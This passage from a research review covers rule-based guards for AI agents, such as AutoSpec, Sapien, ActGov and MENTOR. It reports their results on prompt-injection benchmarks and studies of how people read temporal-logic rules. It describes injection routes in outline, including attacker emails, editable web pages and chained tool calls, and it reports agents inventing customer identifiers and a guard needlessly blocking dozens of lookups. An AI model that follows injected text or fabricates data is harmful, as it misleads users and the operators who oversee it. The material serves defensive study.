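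The experiments also make logic programming look more important than it is. Without it, AutoSpec ranks predicates by coverage counts, and F1 in the programming domain falls from 0.98 to 0.20. Both scores were measured on the learning traces, and both runs started from a rule that never fired rather than from the expert rules. In the household domain, where AutoSpec started from the expert rules, F1 fell from 0.933 to 0.758. The household result is a better guide to what a firm with existing rules would gain from logic programming. Chaining edits also helped, since F1 in the programming domain reached only 0.72 when AutoSpec could make just one edit at a time.

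### Why agreement with labels is not a proof

AutoSpec's verifier replays a fixed list of traces and doesn't search for others, so finding no disagreement settles only the weaker of Jha and Seshia's two questions. Even a statistical guarantee of an error rate below 1% requires about 300 fresh, independent cases without a mistake, roughly five times as many as the programming test contained. Rules have the advantage of consistency, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a wrong rule or a missing exception therefore produces the same wrong answer every time.

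One way to reduce the risk is to delay new rules until enough evidence supports them. In *VEPA*, Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose edits to a rule set after each batch of labelled events. A deterministic check rejects any rule set in which one rule could permit an event that another refuses. Each field of an event has a fixed list of possible values, so the check covers every event that the vocabulary can describe. A new rule that passes the check takes effect only after 13 supporting cases if there are no contrary ones, about 32 if there is one, and about 51 if there are two.

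The threshold only requires the median estimate of the rule's error rate to be below 5%. Thirteen supporting cases are enough to meet it, but they leave a 49% chance (0.95¹⁴) that the true rate is above 5%. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 58 supporting cases. Even this calculation is optimistic, because the language model may have proposed the rule in response to some of the same cases.

The test is stronger than AutoSpec's because the rules were applied to each batch before its labels were available. On a mixed stream drawn from 3,293 events, F1 reached about 0.86 on the events that the active rules covered. On those same events, RIPPER, a standard rule-learning algorithm from 1995, scored 0.79, and a guard that stored its lessons as text for a language model scored 0.80. (F1 here is averaged over "allow" and "refuse", so it isn't directly comparable with AutoSpec's.) When Nguyen and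 colleagues removed the deterministic check, F1 fell by 0.13 in a test that counted uncovered events as errors. However, a language model fills in the fields of each event, and the check cannot detect errors in them.

### Sapien: a rule set for one request

AutoSpec and VEPA maintain rules that apply to every request. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that no such rules can suit a general-purpose assistant. The assistant has to be able to make a payment if the user asks it to refund whoever sent money last week, but any payment is wrong if the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A rule that applies to every request has to allow payments in both cases or in neither.

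Sapien therefore has a language model write a new rule set for each request. The model sees only the request and the documentation of the tools, so an attacker's email can't influence it. A separate program then checks every tool call against the rules. The rules are stateful, meaning that what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and seen. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the rule set requires the agent to

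1. list the invoices, and then
2. make a payment for which the vendor is Acme and the amount matches an invoice in that list.

This blocks a payment to another vendor, a payment of an invented amount, and a payment made before the agent reads the list. Like the temporal rules with data, it ties the payment to an earlier event, but nobody has to foresee the task.

Two further features handle requests that the model can't fully translate into rules in advance. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, the first rule set allows only fetching the page. After the agent fetches it, the language model writes rules for the listed tasks. This gives the page as much authority as the request, which is what the user asked for, but anyone who can edit the page can then add tasks. The rules can also include a narrow yes-or-no question for a language model, such as whether an email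 faithfully summarises a file. If an attacker fools that model, the other conditions on recipient and order still apply.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the rule sets under the assumption that an attacker controls the agent completely. For each pair of a user request and an attacker's goal, they asked whether the rules allow any sequence of calls that achieves the goal:

1. If the rules forbid a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
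2. If the rules allow a known attack sequence from the benchmark, where there is one, the attack succeeds.
3. Otherwise, Gemini 3.8 Flash reads the rules and the goal and searches for a sequence that works.
4. The researchers decide any remaining cases by hand.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in an agent's data, Sapien's rules stopped 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. A simple list of allowed tools, also written for each request, stopped 83% to 87%. Toolathlon has longer tasks and attacks that misuse the tools a task needs. In its full test of 212 attacks, Sapien stopped 65% and the list stopped 32%.

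This test is demanding because an agent's own resistance to the attack does not count. It is not a proof, since a language model or a person may overlook an attack sequence. It evaluates Sapien on known goals, and Sapien does not run it when a new request arrives. In normal use, the model that writes the rules criticises its own draft once before the rules take effect.

Most of the successful attacks worked through the content of a message or file, which fixed predicates cannot assess. On Toolathlon, another 16% succeeded because the rules were looser than necessary, for example by fixing a file's folder but not its name. In one AgentDojo case, the language model got a parameter's name wrong, so the rules left the real parameter unrestricted. A reviewer or a simple program could have found that mistake by comparing the rule with the tool's documentation. Tiffany and colleagues nevertheless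 conclude that language models can now provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies".

### Lasting rules or temporary ones

A firm therefore has to choose between lasting rules that people review and temporary rules that only machines check. Temporary rules save reviewers' time. If an agent handles 10,000 requests, each with its own rule set, and a review takes two minutes, people would need 333 hours to review them all. A temporary rule can also be much narrower than a lasting one, because it only has to fit one task.

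A gap in a lasting rule can affect any of the 10,000 requests until somebody finds it, but one correction then closes it. If 2% of temporary rule sets are too loose, only 200 requests are exposed, but nobody knows which ones. The firm could save the temporary rule sets and have a reviewer read a random sample. If the reviewer found no serious fault in 300 of them, and would have noticed one, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all such rule sets have a serious fault. This would show how reliable the rule writer is overall, but it would not check every rule set or stop a bad one from taking effect.

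Another difference is that a lasting rule states what the firm allows, while Sapien's rules state what the user asked for. Tiffany and colleagues explicitly leave other mechanisms to judge whether the request is acceptable. If a bookkeeper asks the payments agent to send 900 to a regular supplier, Sapien has no basis for requiring the confirmation that the accountant wanted. Improving the rule writer would not fix this, because the accountant's limit appears in neither the request nor the tool documentation.

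Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RePolicy*, trained a small language model to choose the relevant safety policies from a written library and then judge an agent's trace against them. The policies it chose included the right one about 98.5% of the time, and its average F1 over six benchmarks was 88.2%, compared with 84.2% for the best general model. People can review the library, but the model still interprets the text and makes the final decision, so approving a policy doesn't determine how the model will apply it.

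A firm can instead require each action to pass both kinds of rule. The temporary rules can then only narrow what the reviewed rules permit, just as a fraud classifier can only narrow rule 4. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a similar system in *ActGov*. Its lasting rules forbid, for example, sending data out on the instructions of an untrusted source, whatever the task. Its temporary permissions limit each task to the tools and resources needed for the user's request.

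A language model drafts ActGov's lasting rules from tool descriptions, harmless traces and past failures. An SMT solver then searches for cases where the rules allow something that a stated security requirement forbids, and the model uses any such case to redraft the rules. This is the ideal form of counterexample-guided synthesis, in which the verifier covers every case in a finite vocabulary. Administrators confirm the rules before deployment, and the rules stay fixed while the agent works.

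*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) also uses lasting rules, and proves that the program checking each tool call follows the rules' formal meaning exactly. In tests with five Qwen models, agents made at least 33 forbidden calls without this guard and none with it. That result follows from the design, so it shows that the guard works as intended, but not that the rules forbid the right calls.

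ActGov's proof does not cover the conversion of text into data. Some values in its vocabulary, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an untrusted email, depend on how a language model interprets the conversation. If the model misidentifies the source, the rules can permit an unsafe payment even though every proof about them is correct.

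## Tests on agent benchmarks: what rules catch and what they cost

AutoSpec scored well on new programming traces, but it had learned its rules from very similar ones. In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues tested the opposite approach. They wrote five general temporal rules that mention no particular application and checked recorded runs from public benchmarks against them. Each rule requires an earlier approval for one class of risky action:

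- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- operating or reconfiguring a device

A program assigned each tool call to a class by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name. It recognised approvals in the same way, but one of its patterns was "ack", so at first it treated adding a user to Slack as an approval and ignored every risky action that followed. Fixing this and a similar error raised the share of attacks detected on one benchmark from 61.6% to 70.1%.

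### Replaying recorded attacks

The recordings came mainly from AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks hidden in an agent's data, and from a second benchmark, STAC. Each STAC attack is a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually, and the last call does the damage.

| Recorded runs | Number | Runs on which a rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
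| AgentDojo, GPT-4o with no attack | 123 | 29.3% (95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%) |
| STAC, attack chains | 483 | 71.8% |

Kekatos and colleagues ran MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules, unmodified on STAC. Two other monitors, one of them formally verified, flagged the same number of chains. This is good evidence that the software evaluated the rules correctly, but not that the rules are good. STAC also contains no harmless runs, so a rule that blocked everything would score 100%.

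The AgentDojo results varied widely between its four suites of tasks:

| Suite | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

Banking has the highest detection rate but the least useful alarms, because banking agents routinely move money as part of their work. An attacked run still includes the user's own task, so a rule would probably have fired in most of the attacked banking runs even without the attack.

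In 52.4% of all successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, which would leave time to step in. But the user's task, rather than the attack, probably triggered some of those early alarms. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that rules this broad can select runs for people to review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

### Why the temporal rules only tested the type of action

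The rule for deletions is

□∀a (delete(a) → ◆approved(a))

No AgentDojo run contains an approval, so "approved" is always false and the formula reduces to "never delete anything". A list of forbidden words in tool names would have given the same verdicts. Only 6 of STAC's 483 chains contain approval calls. Neither benchmark records times, so they can't be used to test a rule such as "approved within the last 24 hours".

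The approvals are missing because users in AgentDojo and STAC rarely or never give them, so better record-keeping would not have helped. An approval is a reply to a proposed action, and AgentDojo's user sends only one message, at the start. STAC's users send further messages, but they grant permission before the harmful step in only three chains. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. In 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs, the customer gave permission before the agent changed anything. However, τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection. Kekatos and colleagues suggest that the most useful new benchmark would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

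The missing approvals also affect what the 29.3% means. AgentDojo counts a run as harmless if it contains no attack. If an agent moved money without approval in such a run, it still broke the rule, and the monitor was correct to report a violation. The target rule is at fault because it requires approvals in a setting where nobody can give them.

The rules also did badly on R-Judge, a set of labelled agent records in which most of the danger lies in what the text means. They fired on 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

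### Rules about particular payees and recipients

AgentDojo's traces record whom the agent paid or emailed, so rules can check the recipient. Kekatos and colleagues replaced "no transfer without approval" with a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee does not appear in the account's earlier records. They wrote a similar rule for emails to people outside the user's contacts.

| Suite and rule (GPT-4o) | Successful attacks detected | Harmless runs flagged |
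|---|---|---|
| Banking, any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking, transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Workspace, any data sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Workspace, email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Each row shows the result for one rule, so these figures are not comparable with the totals for all five rules. False alarms in banking fell by nearly half, and most of the detection remained.

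The harmless samples are small, though, and the drop from 44% to 24% is only from 11 runs to 6. Recordings from other models give a larger sample, in which the payee rule removed 75 alarms from 700 harmless banking runs (about 11 percentage points) and the recipient rule removed 37 from 1,376 workspace runs (about 3 points). The GPT-4o figures therefore probably overstate the benefit. The benefit is also smaller when the other general rules stay in force. With both narrower rules across all four suites, the share of harmless runs flagged fell from 29.0% to 24.2%, while detection barely changed (69.9% to 69.4%).

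Untrusted content in a trace can mislead rules that rely on it, and requiring trusted provenance restored detection in Kekatos and colleagues' tests.

### Blocking an action and finishing the task

A replay can't show what an agent does after a rule blocks it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran live agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They report that a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

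The second figure is the safe success rate. For each of n tasks, let r be 1 if the agent leaves the database in the correct final state and 0 otherwise, and let v be 1 if the agent breaks at least one safety rule along the way. Then

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ r(1 − v)

A task counts toward the safe success rate only if r is 1 and v is 0. The ordinary success rate ignores v. The unsafe success rate is the ordinary rate minus the safe rate.

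A gate can block most unsafe actions and still leave the agent with few safely completed tasks. Suppose a payments agent attempts 20 tasks and proposes 50 unsafe actions, of which the gate blocks 47, or 94%. The other three get through in three different tasks, two of which the agent completes. In the remaining 17 tasks, it finishes one and gives up on 16 after a block. Its success rate is 3/20, or 15%, and its safe success rate is 1/20, or 5%. If it had found a permitted way to finish all 17, its safe success rate would have been 85% with the same blocking rate. Even with a high blocking rate, a long task can be likely to include a violation. If each unsafe proposal has an independent 6% chance of getting through, a task with ten of them has a 46% chance of at least one violation.

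Sah and colleagues used two fairly small open-weight models. The verifier was a language model with the domain's policy in its prompt, so this was not a test of symbolic rules. After a rejection, the agent could try again, and the third attempt in a turn went through even if the verifier rejected it.

| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, with verifier | Tokens used, relative to no verifier |
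|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

Safe success was close to zero without a verifier and rose slightly or stayed the same with one, so the table doesn't support the common reading that blocking destroys safe success. The clearest drawback was extra computation, part of which went to a separate planning step that the design with the verifier also included. Rejections did little harm to ordinary success. Agents completed 18.7% of the runs in which the verifier rejected something and no tool reported an error, compared with 21.3% of the runs with neither a rejection nor a tool error.

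The figures were low mainly because agents made up identifiers. In one run, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted this. The audit found violations of this type in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. But the verifier was instructed to approve every search for a customer's identity, including those with made-up details. The 94% blocking figure is for the same model and domain, and it is hard to reconcile with violations in nearly every run unless the two figures count different things.

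Sah and colleagues propose checking that every identifier in a tool call appeared earlier in the session, but they did not test this check. A temporal rule with data could express it.

Other experiments used guards written as ordinary code, with conflicting results. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested ToolGuard, which checks tool calls with fixed code, on airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. With ToolGuard, the agent, based on GPT 5.4, correctly handled 96.9% of the tasks it should refuse, up from 86.5% without a guard. But its success rate on changes that the airline's policy permits fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. Overall success fell only from 64.0% to 57.5%, so that figure alone would mostly hide the drop on permitted changes.

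*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the opposite effect in the same airline domain. Fixed checks before each change to the database raised the success rate of a weaker model, gpt-4o-mini, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain reappeared with new random seeds. Without the checks, many of the agent's mistakes corrupted the database and produced no error message. When a check rejected a change, the agent learned that something was wrong. An agent that often makes such mistakes may therefore gain more from the checks than it loses, while a more capable agent has more good actions for a faulty check to block.

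### Telling the agent what to do instead

Supporters of run-time rules can reply that agents fail after a block because nobody tells them how to proceed. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built MENTOR, a shield that suggests a permitted action whenever it blocks one. In their example, a business travel manual allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. If the agent tries to book business class for a non-urgent trip, MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the sentence in the manual that the rule comes from, and proposes the same flight in economy.

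MENTOR's rules come from a loop much like CEGIS:

1. A language model translates the manual into temporal rules and constraints on the arguments of tool calls.
2. A second model writes test traces and labels each one as compliant or not.
3. A program applies the rules to the traces and returns every disagreement as a counterexample.
4. The first model revises the rules or disputes the label, and a third model settles any disputes that remain.

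The verifier in this loop tests the rules on a sample that a language model labelled, so the finished rules are not proven correct, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge. In the next stage, an exact algorithm treats the task as a game between the agent and its environment and calculates, for each point in the game, which calls would make a compliant finish impossible and which would bring it closer. MENTOR blocks the first kind and recommends the second. It also stops the agent from ending the task while a required step is missing, up to a limit on the number of calls.

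Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with three other guards on tasks from MANTRA, a benchmark that checks whether agents complete tasks in accordance with a manual. DynaGuard is a language model that judges each call. Progent checks calls against rules that a language model can rewrite during the run. The third was AgentSpec, with rules that MENTOR's own loop had written. Averaged over four open-weight agents, the shares of successful runs were:

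| Manual | No guard | DynaGuard | Progent | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 56% | 36% | 58% | 65% | 76% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 51% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 72% |
| Retail | 31% | 26% | 34% | 39% | 48% |
| Airline | 45% | 36% | 46% | 51% | 65% |

Agents succeeded less often with DynaGuard than with no guard because it blocked calls unnecessarily, as its traces show. In one airline task, it blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly classified all of them as needing the user's confirmation. In the business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in five of those 13 the agent never booked any flight.

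The gap between AgentSpec and MENTOR is only a rough measure of what advice adds, because the two systems also use different rule languages. With Qwen3.6, the strongest of the four agents, AgentSpec was slightly ahead of MENTOR on two of the four manuals.

Stronger agents often gained less. On the banking tasks of AgentOrca, another benchmark, the share of tasks that Llama 3.1 completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0% to 76%, while Qwen3.6 went from 82% to 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 23% to 26% on the MANTRA retail tasks. Even with advice, some agents still fail at least one attempt on most tasks.

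These gains also depend on the labeler, the language model that turns the user's request and free-text tool results into values for the predicates. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, one agent completed 80% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks correctly in all three attempts. With the same rules and open-weight labelers that had no special training, that share fell to between 2% and 7%.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of the advice matters too. They compared two systems on τ²-bench, both with GPT 5.4 as agent and verifier. PolicyGuard checks a proposed change to the customer's account and, if it blocks the change, explains what is missing. PolicyGuide follows a flowchart of the whole procedure and advises the agent from the start of the conversation. The figures are the shares of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

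| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Advice after a block helped with airline tasks but did almost nothing in telecom. The telecom policy prescribes long sequences of diagnosing a fault, instructing the customer and checking the result, so an agent can go wrong long before it proposes a change that PolicyGuard would check. Advice therefore recovers some of the lost utility, but mainly when the block comes early enough for the agent to correct its course.

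PolicyGuide's enforcement is less strict in return. A language model decides whether the agent has completed each step, and the gate stops only the first unauthorised change after each message from the user, so the same change would go through if the agent ignored the advice and immediately tried again. MENTOR keeps blocking the repeated change, but it doesn't cover what the agent says to a customer.

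Success rates can also be wrong because the benchmark misses violations. One task in SOP-Bench is to look up a patient's details and then register the patient. Anand and colleagues found that the scoring program ignored what the agent entered in the registration. In 68% of the runs scored as successes for an unshielded Qwen3 agent, the entries didn't match the details the agent had looked up. A firm that relied on these scores would mistake unsafe runs for safe ones and see little benefit in a rule that blocked the bad registrations.

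### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. They used GRADE, a scheme from medical research that rates how close a reported figure is likely to be to the true one. On its four-grade scale, which runs from Very Low to High, they rated two claims Moderate and seven Very Low.

The two claims rated Moderate are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually produce well-formed temporal logic. Neither is about whether run-time rules work. The claim that temporal rules achieve full compliance in closed domains rests on two studies and is rated Very Low.

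The verifier tax is also rated Very Low. Dantas and colleagues lowered the rating by one grade because the study used a single benchmark configuration and gave no confidence interval for its main figures, another because it covered only customer-service tasks, and a third because no other group had repeated it. They cite a separate benchmark on which the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while respecting every safety constraint, but nothing was blocking the agents there. They summarize the claim as "enforcement reduces the safe success rate", which goes further than Sah and colleagues' results, where the rate never fell when agents had a verifier with the policy.

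The review has weaknesses of its own, most of which it discloses. One person selected the studies and didn't keep the individual screening records. Three of the authors later screened only the titles and abstracts from a repeated search. They found 11 relevant papers missing from the review, one of which appeared after the original search, and judged three of the included studies to be out of scope. The grades may also be too high, because the review started every claim at High, whereas GRADE normally starts observational evidence at Low. The two Moderate claims each lost one grade, so with the stricter start they would be Very Low as well. The systematic search ended in May 2026, so the grades don't reflect the replay study, MENTOR or PolicyGuide.

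## Studies of people reading and judging the rules

Only experiments with human readers can show whether an accountant or compliance officer who reads a rule before an agent runs under it would notice that the rule is wrong, and there are few such experiments. Benchmark tests show only what the rule does once the agent is running.

### Judging whether a rule guarantees a safe result

The most direct test comes from Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They had 62 adults judge rules for a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which combines temporal operators with measurements and time limits, and they restricted how the blue team could move on a grid. Blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which never moved. For each map and rule, participants chose one of three answers:

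- The rule is valid, because every plan that follows it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can follow it.
- The rule is invalid, because some plan follows it and loses.

A hypothetical rule might require blue to stay two squares away from red for the first 10 steps and bring the flag home by step 30. Blue could obey this rule and still run into a red agent at step 15, so the last answer is correct.

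After some practice with feedback, participants each judged 30 cases and got an average of 13.6 right, or 45%. Random guessing would score 33%, but always answering "valid" without reading the rules would score about 50%, because half of the cases in the pool were valid.

Participants tended to answer "valid". They were right about most of the valid rules and wrong about most of the rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan instead of considering every plan. A reader of the payments agent's rule 3 could make the same mistake by trying a small payment to a regular supplier, seeing that the rule permits it, and approving the rule. To find the flaw, the reader has to look for a payment that the rule permits but the accountant would block.

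This bias can limit how much a review reduces the share of wrong rules. If 10 of 100 rules are wrong, and a reviewer approves 90% of the correct rules and 60% of the wrong ones, the approved set contains 81 correct rules and 6 wrong ones. About 7% of the approved rules are wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so a firm can't rely on reviewers to point out the rules they might have misjudged. People who knew formal methods tended to score a little higher, but the 13 most familiar with the field were very confident even when they were wrong.

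Participants saw each rule as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the English text, but the format had no detectable effect on accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main obstacle. Rule complexity had no detectable effect either, though all the rules were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols).

The task was hard because participants had to consider every plan that a rule allows, which is the verifier's job in CEGIS. A firm with a formal target can leave this to a solver. If the target exists only in people's heads, a reviewer has to do what these participants did, usually with a vaguer idea of success than winning a game. But a reviewer who knows the firm's payments well may think of dangerous cases that a newcomer would miss.

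Siu and colleagues also checked how other researchers had supported the claim that temporal logic is easy for people to interpret. Of the 25 papers they found from 2012 to 2022 that made such a claim, three cited relevant social science, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

### How people misread temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with temporal logic. They began the project after a robotics researcher explained the logic incorrectly in a talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They first collected questions and answers from 90 students on a logic course, then tested the most revealing questions on 57 later students, 29 researchers who had used temporal logic, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud.

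Most of the questions were about a panel of coloured lights. In the formulas below, □ means "at every step", ◇ means "now or at some later step", ○ means "at the next step" and U means "until".

| Formula | What some people thought it said | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| Red U Green | Red stays on until Green comes on, but Green may never come on | Green must come on at some point |
| Red U Green | Red must go off when Green comes on | Red may stay on |
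| Red → ○○○Red | Whenever Red is on, it is on again three steps later | This holds for the first step only |
| □(Red → (○¬Red ∧ ○○Red)) | Red blinks forever | Red blinks forever if it ever comes on |
| ◇(Red ∧ ○□¬Red) | Red is on at exactly one step | Red comes on at least once and eventually stays off |

About half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 made the first mistake when they translated formulas into English. When asked to write a formula saying that Red is on exactly once, 15 students and two formal methods researchers mistakenly wrote the last formula.

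These misreadings can introduce errors into agent rules. Xiao and colleagues' formula for confirmations, (¬send U confirm) ∨ □¬send, needs its second half because U requires a confirmation to come eventually. An editor who misreads U might delete that half as redundant, and the monitor would then report a violation in every session without a confirmation, even if the agent sent nothing. A missing □ is more dangerous. The rule "pay → ◇recorded" applies only to the first event of a trace, so an agent that starts by reading its inbox can then make any number of unrecorded payments without violating it.

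People made fewer mistakes when reading formulas than when writing them:

| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

This favours having a program or language model write the rules and a person read them. But if a researcher has an independent 15% chance of misreading each formula, the chance of reading ten formulas correctly is only about 20%. The chance is probably higher for ordinary rules, since Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already exposed misunderstandings, and their participants worked without the software that would normally let them try out a formula.

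Familiar words can cause errors too. In one version of the language, the operator for "at the next step" was called "after". Some students wrote "Red after (not Red)" as they would in English, but the software accepted it with a different meaning. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which computer scientists trained in Z, another formal language, reverted to everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real things. A predicate called "payee known" may therefore lead readers to rely on what they know about payees instead of on the rule itself.

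### Favourable results from 2026

Two of the systems that produce rules for agents and applications come with much more encouraging reader studies. *AutoSpec*, which edits expert rules using labelled traces, reports a study with 10 practitioners who had more than a year's experience with machine learning systems. In each of four scenarios, they saw a trace, its correct label, and explanations of the decision from AutoSpec's rules and from a language model classifier. They then rated both methods from 1 to 5:

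| | AutoSpec's rules | Language model classifier |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the decision is to understand | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| How easy the method is to improve | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust in using it in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

Participants preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. Ten people each rated four scenarios, giving 40 ratings per cell, so a mean of 4.97 for understanding implies that all but one of those ratings were 5. Because almost all the ratings are at the top of the scale, they can't be used to tell a good rule from a flawed one that is equally easy to follow. For example, a practitioner could give the rule for network calls a 5 without noticing that its package-manager exception allows uploads.

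The ratings for improvement are more informative. Participants suggested precise edits to the rules, but doubted that changing the classifier's prompt would fix one error without causing others. This suggests that readable rules help people fix an error once they know about it. The evidence would be stronger if *AutoSpec* also reported whether the suggested edits worked.

Vatsa and colleagues ran a study of AutoCedar, which turns written requirements into access rules. Fourteen people read the requirements, a specific request and extracts from two rule sets, one from AutoCedar and one that a language model had written directly. Without knowing the source of either set, they judged which one handled the request better. They picked AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers, the language model's in 8, and a tie or neither in the other 8. The preference for AutoCedar was stronger for a health records system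 (52 of 56 answers) than for a grade book (30 of 42).

Participants explained their choices by criticising rule sets that gave broad permissions or had no field for a necessary condition, such as which patient a user represents. These faults were real, as the directly written rules for health records decided only 51 of 189 requests correctly in Vatsa and colleagues' separate accuracy test. Readers can evidently recognise the better of two rule sets when the difference is large and they are shown a relevant request. In an ordinary review, they would have only one rule set and have to think of the request themselves. Vatsa and colleagues state that the study neither proves the rules correct nor tests AutoCedar with human reviewers.

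### Why these results need not conflict

Participants in the 2023 study had to determine whether a rule was wrong, whereas AutoSpec's participants already knew the right answer for each trace and AutoCedar's had a second rule set for comparison. Someone can find a rule clear, prefer it to a language model's judgement, and still miss an error in it. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants could follow a transparent model without noticing its mistakes.

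The rule languages also differ. AutoSpec's rules and Cedar rules are short conditions on one event or request, with no temporal operators to misread. Another experiment suggests that people still often miss errors in such rules when they have no help. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) gave people with programming experience a description of who should have access to what, along with four candidate rule sets. One candidate was correct, and the others permitted too much, too little, or both. People who simply read the candidates chose the correct one 40% to 46% of the time.

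This is better than the 25% expected from guessing among the four, but the rule sets were textbook-sized and involved no order or time. Temporal logic therefore adds to the difficulty but doesn't fully explain it. Part of the difficulty is combining several conditions in one's head. In the grade book example, a teaching assistant can also be a student, so a rule for students may affect someone the reader was thinking of only as an assistant.

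### Training, structure and examples

Because the format of a rule made little difference in the 2023 study, researchers have tried other ways to help readers. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) borrowed a teaching method, having people work out examples for themselves. Their 55 participants judged rules for a similar grid game, this time choosing only between "valid" and "invalid". Some participants had to draw three routes that followed the rule and won before answering "valid", or one that followed the rule and lost before answering "invalid". For one group, software also checked whether each route followed the rule.

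| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Drawing routes took nearly twice as long and brought little or no improvement.

The routes help explain why. In the group without checking, 34% of the routes didn't follow the rule. When a rule was invalid, people who drew correct routes were more likely to get the answer wrong. They had understood the rule well enough to find three winning routes, but that didn't show that every route the rule allowed would win. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing routes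 that a rule allows, or having software find them.

Software that finds the cases seems to help more. Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK, which works much like CEGIS with a person as the judge:

1. A language model or another source supplies several candidate rules for the same description.
2. A program finds cases on which the candidates disagree and shows the person two at a time.
3. The person accepts or rejects each case.
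4. Each candidate that gives a different answer gets a vote against it, and two such votes eliminate it.
5. The process ends when only one candidate with enough support remains, or when none do.

If the candidates were rules 3 and 4 of the payments agent, PICK would show the accountant an unconfirmed payment of 900 to a regular supplier. The accountant would only have to judge this case and wouldn't need to come up with it.

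Prasad and colleagues tested the tool with 50 people per group. Some groups could see the candidate rules while they judged the cases, and others could not. The table shows how many people ended with the correct rule or, in the last row, correctly rejected all the candidates:

| Task | Reading the rules only | Judging cases, rules visible | Judging cases, rules hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
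| Access to a grade book | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Pattern for valid dates, no correct candidate | 26% | 70% | 66% |

The improvements for accounting documents and dates are statistically significant in both groups. For the grade book, only the group that could see the rules improved significantly, and the improvement for servers could be due to chance. People who failed with PICK also tended to fail more safely than people who only read the access rules. They more often rejected every candidate, which leaves the firm with no rule instead of a subtly wrong one.

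Hiding the rules had no detectable effect on accuracy in any task, which casts doubt on the idea that people audit rules by reading them. The formal language was still essential because it let a program calculate exactly where two rules differ. This advantage may grow with the size of the rule set, since a request stays short no matter how many rules apply to it.

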